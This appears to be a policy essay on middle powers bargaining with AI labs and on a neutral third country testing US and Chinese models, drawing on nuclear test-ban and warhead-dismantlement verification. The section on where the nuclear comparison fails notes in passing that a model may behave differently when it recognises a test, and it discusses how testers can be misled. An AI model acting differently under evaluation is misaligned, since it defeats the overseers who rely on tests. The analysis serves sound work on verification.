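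The companies also committed to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. A government can cite this commitment only once it has such standards. Canada has no law on frontier models, so a lab could keep the commitment there without doing anything new. Australia, which was not among the first signatories, may be the first of the three main countries able to use it.

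### What Washington could do about it

The Trump administration opposes strong regulation of AI companies. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. If middle powers organised themselves, according to Brookings, the United States might attach conditions to exports of advanced processors, tighten the terms on which foreigners use American cloud services, or impose tariffs on semiconductors on national security grounds.

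In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's new tax on large digital companies, and the Canadian government dropped the tax two days later. The tax was already law, and the companies would have paid it rather than leave the country. Canada gave up the tax because the US government could put pressure on it in ways that had nothing to do with the companies.

In the model, the country that could switch to a tested rival at a cost of 50 and prevent harm worth 150 might also face retaliatory American tariffs costing it 300. If the chance of those tariffs is *r*, its threat to exclude the company remains credible only while 50 + 300*r* is less than 150. The country should therefore back down if it thinks the chance of retaliation is greater than one in three. A coalition may reduce that chance, because tariffs on five allies hurt more American importers than tariffs on one.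 It may also increase it by making the demand look like a campaign against the United States.

Washington's reaction would depend largely on what the countries ask for. The American government tests unreleased models from five companies, so it can hardly object to government tests as such. In the summer of 2026 it also blocked new models and then allowed their release, in a process that Fortune (2026) described as having few rules and little transparency. If Australia asked labs for the kind of access they already give American testers, Washington would have trouble presenting the request as an attack on American industry, and the labs would already have done most of the preparation. A demand for the power to stop a release worldwide would be much more likely to provoke tariffs.

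### What tests add to a government's hand

A government that bargains without technical staff may not know what to ask for. It might ask a company for "safety checks" and get only a slide presentation. An institute can specify the model version, the tools, the number of runs and the state of the safeguards for a test, and can tell afterwards whether the company did what it agreed to.

Institutes are also the only bodies that can create a shared test. In the invented example, sharing a test reduced the number of countries that had to hold firm from four to two. To share a test, Canadian and Singaporean testers have to agree on how to grade an answer, and each government has to trust the other's records enough not to ask for a second test. The Network's joint exercises were practice for this, although none led a government to accept another's result.

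An institute can also strengthen its government's alternatives. If the Korean institute had tested three rival products and found two acceptable, the science ministry could reject the third and still have two to choose from. This testing doesn't require access to unreleased models, so even an institute that the labs ignore could do it.

Honest testing can also weaken a government's position. Suppose the country in the example believed that excluding a model would prevent harm worth 150, but its institute then found that the safeguards were much better than expected and the true figure was 30. Switching to the rival would cost 50, so the government should now drop its threat. A minister might prefer to withhold the report until the company had signed. If the institute agreed, the company would have good reason to dismiss its next alarming result as a negotiating tactic, and the other countries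 in the coalition would wonder whether they could rely on the shared test.

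## A third country as neutral tester between the United States and China

In September 2026 Kim Myung-joo, the director of the Korean institute, suggested that a third country might one day test AI models for both the United States and China. The two countries have even more reason than a government and a company to dismiss each other's test results as negotiating tactics. If American testers reported that a Chinese model could help someone make a weapon, Beijing would probably suspect a pretext for sanctions, and Washington would be no more willing to accept Chinese test results on GPT-6.2 Astra.

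### What Korea has offered

Kim Dong-won's *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (2026) reports the director's case for Korea as a third-party evaluator. The United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents, and China had not yet given a clear answer. Even if China agreed, someone would have to establish how dangerous the system was, and neither country is likely to let the other examine its most important models. The director said Korea was willing to do the evaluation if a third country was needed. The director also thought that AI might eventually have a control regime like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which international inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them.

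The director called this a premature hope, because Korea would first need frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it. The practical steps so far are small. In August the director discussed international evaluation with the British officials who coordinate the Network, and told them that Korea would take an active part if the national institutes did the work together. The director did not mention any approach to Washington or Beijing.

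Joint testing by the institutes would not be neutral, however, because the United States belongs to the Network and was its first chair, according to Korea AISI, while China has never been a member. China has its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Unless that body took part, Beijing could fairly regard the Network's findings as the opinion of the United States and nine of its partners.

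### Neutrality, independence and competence

A tester is neutral between two countries if it would report the same finding in the same way whichever country it embarrassed, and would guard both countries' secrets equally well. Neutrality is different from independence from companies. An institute that was equally afraid of losing the cooperation of OpenAI and of a Chinese lab might soften both reports by the same amount, and so be neutral but not independent. Neutrality is also different from competence, which is the ability to find a dangerous capability if the model has one.

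A clean report is reassuring only if the tester is both neutral and competent. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that a Chinese model has a certain dangerous ability. Let *m* be the chance that the tester would miss the ability or conceal it, and assume that the tester never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

0.2*m* ÷ (0.2*m* + 0.8)

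If a neutral tester that detects nine out of ten dangerous abilities finds none, the chance that the model has one falls from 20% to about 2%. If the tester detects only half of them, the chance falls to 11%. If Washington believes there is one chance in three that the skilled tester would cover up for China, the probability that a dangerous ability goes unreported, *m*, rises to 0.4, and a clean report lowers the chance only to 9%. With these invented figures, a clean report from an unskilled neutral tester reassures Washington about as much as one from a skilled tester it suspects of favoring China.

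### Whether the rivals want an outside tester

The argument for a third-country tester has four premises: that both rivals want some assurance about each other's systems, that neither trusts the other's tester, that both could trust the same third party, and that this party could run the tests without leaking secrets.

There is some evidence that people want assurance. Miailhe recounts in *Korea's role is essential in slowing down relentless global race in AI* that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at Davos in January that they would welcome slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with the other side. A trusted tester might make one easier to enforce. But these were company executives, and the American government proposed something more modest, a notification system in which each country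 reports its own incidents. Such a system doesn't need a neutral laboratory until one country disputes a report. Demand for testing would be much stronger if the two governments had agreed on a limit, such as a ban on releasing models that can design a pathogen, and each wanted to know whether the other was keeping to it.

The claim about mistrust is easier to accept, but mistrust doesn't always make a third country necessary. Kim Dong-won's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for biological risks, help with cyberattacks and ways around its safeguards. Z.ai and several of its Chinese rivals usually publish their models' weights, so American testers can download them without asking Beijing.

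The leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so the United States can test those models itself. China can't do the same with the best American models, because their makers don't publish the weights. A neutral tester would therefore give China more new information than it gave the United States, at least about released models, and Washington would have less reason to agree. Washington would have more reason if the Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, or if it worried more about models those labs had built but not released.

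### Korea, Singapore and Switzerland

Korea's best claim to the trust of both countries is that it has strong reasons not to offend either. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops there, and China and the United States each bought a little under a fifth of its exports in 2024. But a tester that both sides can punish has an incentive to write an inoffensive report rather than an accurate one. After Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, China restricted tourism to Korea and put pressure on Korean businesses. A Korean institute would have that in mind before publishing bad findings about a Chinese model.

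Beijing would also take into account that Korea is a US ally. CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* presents Korea as a link between American innovation and its use in industry. *Korea urged to engage with both US, China on AI* (Nam, 2026) reports that Kim Sung-han, an expert at a round table, called for Korea to consult Washington about its cooperation with China. Such consultation may be prudent for an ally, but it would disqualify Korea as a neutral tester if it covered the tests themselves.

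Korea can't count on American trust either. One report linked the June order against Anthropic's newest models to a Korean telecom operator's alleged ties to China. According to Nam's *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026), Ha Jung-woo, who helps lead Korea's presidential council on AI strategy, has warned that such controls could return at any time. Korea can't promise China equal treatment if the United States can stop the test of an American model halfway through.

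Competence is a more immediate problem. In September the Korean institute's evaluation office had six people to do technical testing and one who dealt with law and norms. It had five servers, two of them rented. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff. The Korean budget for 2026 was 8.9 billion won (about US$6 million), a fourteenth of the British one. The British staff number is based on that institute's publications. The other figures come from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a Korean lawmaker who was arguing for more resources.

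Lee also wants to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute, now part of ETRI, control of its own budget and appointments. This would matter for a neutral tester because ETRI builds AI models and the ministry above it is paying Korean companies to catch up with the frontier. An American or Chinese lab might worry more about its secrets reaching LG AI Research than about them reaching the other superpower.

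Singapore is a more plausible candidate. It has no defence treaty with the United States, although it lets American warships and military aircraft use its bases, and the American and Chinese governments are used to meeting there. It has also run most of the Network's tests on languages and on agents that leak data. Those tests left out the most sensitive subjects, such as biological weapons, which Singapore would need to add. Its membership of the Network might bother the Chinese government, but Singapore could run a separate programme with Chinese scientists.

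Switzerland has the strongest formal claim to neutrality. Other powers recognised its permanent neutrality in 1815, and in May 2024 Geneva hosted the first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments. Switzerland has excellent technical universities and a large public supercomputer, but it has no institute in the Network and no comparable public record of testing frontier models.

Other governments may not see a legally neutral country as neutral. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, Moscow refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Russia. A more serious case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and read many of its customers' messages. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether foreign intelligence services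 had access to a Swiss testing laboratory.

| | Trust in Washington | Trust in Beijing | Ability to test frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Fairly likely, but the June order covered Koreans | Doubtful, because of the alliance | Six technical evaluators in September 2026 |
| Singapore | Fairly likely | Plausible | Experience of leading joint tests, though not on weapons |
| Switzerland | Fairly likely | Plausible | Strong universities and computers, but no institute in the Network |

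The entries on trust are judgements, since neither superpower has said whom it would accept.

### How seismologists prepared a test ban

Nuclear arms control offers evidence that countries outside a rivalry can help verify an agreement between the rivals. Seismometers can record the waves from an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, but small explosions are hard to distinguish from the many natural earthquakes.

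Governments had discussed monitoring nuclear tests since 1958 without building a system to do it. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, left a 1973 expert meeting convinced that occasional meetings would never produce one. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but many came from countries without nuclear weapons, including Canada, Japan, Australia and Norway. A Swede chaired the group throughout its 20 years.

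By 1978 the group had designed the outline of a system, with more than 50 seismic stations sending data to international centres for analysis. National teams would routinely send short summaries, such as the time and strength of each signal, and supply the full recording when someone asked for it. The group then tested the design in three large trials, which Dahlman (2013) describes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*

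| Trial | Countries | Stations | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| April to June 1991 | 34 | 60 | The same three and Canberra |
| January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 | 133 | One, near Washington |

The participants practised mostly on earthquakes, so no government had to reveal anything about its weapons. The trials also exposed faults that would not have been visible in a design on paper. In 1991, when Peter Basham of Canada coordinated the work, the four centres analysed reports from the same network but often disagreed. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four. More than half of the signals national teams submitted matched no identified event, and coverage was dense in Europe but thin in Africa and South America.

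The third trial used a single centre, in Virginia, with an international staff. After a year, NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) reported that in well-covered regions the network performed as the theory predicted, but that it had taken much longer than expected to recruit countries. Governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that year, and its seismic monitoring network grew out of the group's design. The monitoring system operates even though the treaty has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have never ratified it.

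Sweden's neutrality probably helped to get the group started, but the data didn't have to come from neutral countries. Norway was a member of NATO, and the United States paid for its large seismic array, NORSAR. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, researchers compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that it had detected every test. During the treaty negotiations, PRIO's Swedish counterpart, SIPRI, noted that NATO countries wholly or partly owned most of the planned monitoring facilities. Russian scientists could accept this because they could analyse the shared data in Moscow and check Norway's recordings against those from their own stations, so they didn't have to trust Norway.

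### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, dealt with a problem closer to AI testing. Foreign inspectors invited to confirm that a country is dismantling a nuclear warhead can't examine the warhead freely, because they might learn how to build one. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the first attempt by a nuclear state and a non-nuclear state to work together on methods for verifying dismantlement.

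Their main device was an information barrier. A detector measures the gamma radiation from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compares it with the radiation expected from the declared material. The unit shows a green light if they match and a red one if they don't, then deletes the measurements. The two countries designed it jointly and each built one, because inspectors who see only the light have to be sure nobody has rigged it.

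Britain and Norway tried the method in Norway with a mock warhead containing radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. To avoid spreading secrets, they swapped roles, so that Norwegians played the nuclear state and Britons the foreign inspectors. After a preparatory visit in December 2008, the inspectors followed the whole dismantling in June 2009. They sealed containers and doorways with tags of glitter set in glue, photographed the random patterns, and later checked that nobody had replaced the tags. The device's light turned green all four times they used it, and the inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the same object throughout.

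They could not show that the object had been a warhead in the first place. The two countries called this the initialization problem and left it unsolved. There were also smaller failures, such as seals that peeled off painted walls. The report concluded that "the inspectors will never be 100 per cent confident".

A second exercise, in December 2010, took place at a working British nuclear weapons establishment, this time with Norwegians as the inspectors, and went worse than the first. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that the hosts put security first and withheld the building plans, and that the inspectors left without a full picture of the site or of how someone might smuggle material out. Work on the information barrier went better. In 2012 the team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and by 2015 the device could identify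 weapons-grade material in a laboratory, though the two governments still considered it a research tool.

These results show that a country without a dangerous technology can help design ways of checking it. They are weaker evidence about neutrality, because Britain and Norway are allies. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily confidence could break down, even between close allies.

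The closest precedent for the Korean idea is the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, in which the United States and Russia worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on how the agency could verify material from their weapons. The three developed methods and a model agreement. The agency was available and had the technical means, but Washington and Moscow lost interest and never put the agreement into effect.

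### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is that a nuclear explosion can be detected from abroad, so the Soviet Union could not stop Norway from recording its tests. A 1969 study by seismologists from ten countries found that tests of 10 kilotons or more were easy to detect worldwide, though those below one kiloton were much harder. Satellites can find a large AI data centre and help analysts estimate its power supply, but a tester has to run the model inside to learn whether it can write malicious software, and the AI company can refuse access.

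A neutral tester given access to a model would still face the initialization problem, because a lab could give it a weaker model than the one the lab uses. The tester could calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the model changes. Inspectors could then compare it with the fingerprint of the model on the lab's servers, but they would have to enter the data centre to do so. Weights are also far easier to copy than plutonium, and the lab might be running a stronger model in another building.

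An information barrier for AI would let a tester assess a model without either side seeing the other's material, but it would make testing mistakes harder to find. The lab would load its model into a sealed computer, the tester would load the secret questions, and the computer would report only whether the model had exceeded an agreed score. Testers find many of their mistakes by reading the test records, as they did with the wrong file name in the Network's hacking tests. A sealed computer would have counted the resulting failures as evidence that the model was safe. Unlike plutonium, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

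The barrier protects less if it lets testers read the records. The institute would then hold detailed accounts of how an American model attacks a power grid and where a Chinese model's safeguards fail, and both countries' intelligence services would want to steal them. An honest third country could still leak these secrets if its computers were badly defended, and a staff of six evaluators can't also provide first-rate security.

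Some research on verifying AI agreements suggests a narrower role. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training. Inspectors could later repeat parts of the training and check that the snapshots matched the developer's account, to find out whether the developer had broken a limit on large training runs. They would have to do this on computers that both sides trust. Switzerland or Singapore could provide the building, electricity and guards while American and Chinese specialists checked the equipment together. The host would need far less expertise in AI than a tester, and neither side would have to rely on the host's report of the result. This would verify how a developer had trained a model, but not what the model could do.

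Korea could also begin with open-weight models, which everyone can study without revealing a secret, as seismologists can with earthquakes. It could run the same tests on Chinese and American models, identify each model by name, and give the full records to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its Chinese counterpart. Either could repeat the tests and complain about mistakes. If the institute's five servers were too few, the government could lend the institute some idle chips.

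Such a programme would show whether the institute reports bad news about both countries in the same way, and would give the two rivals' scientists a reason to compare results before their governments have agreed on anything. It wouldn't settle whether Beijing or Washington would give Koreans access to an unreleased model. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* describes a similar nuclear proposal from Brazil and Norway for a group, open to as many countries as possible, that would develop methods without waiting for a treaty. The seismologists had eight years before their first large trial, but an AI group would have to publish much sooner because most of the models it tested would be obsolete within a year.
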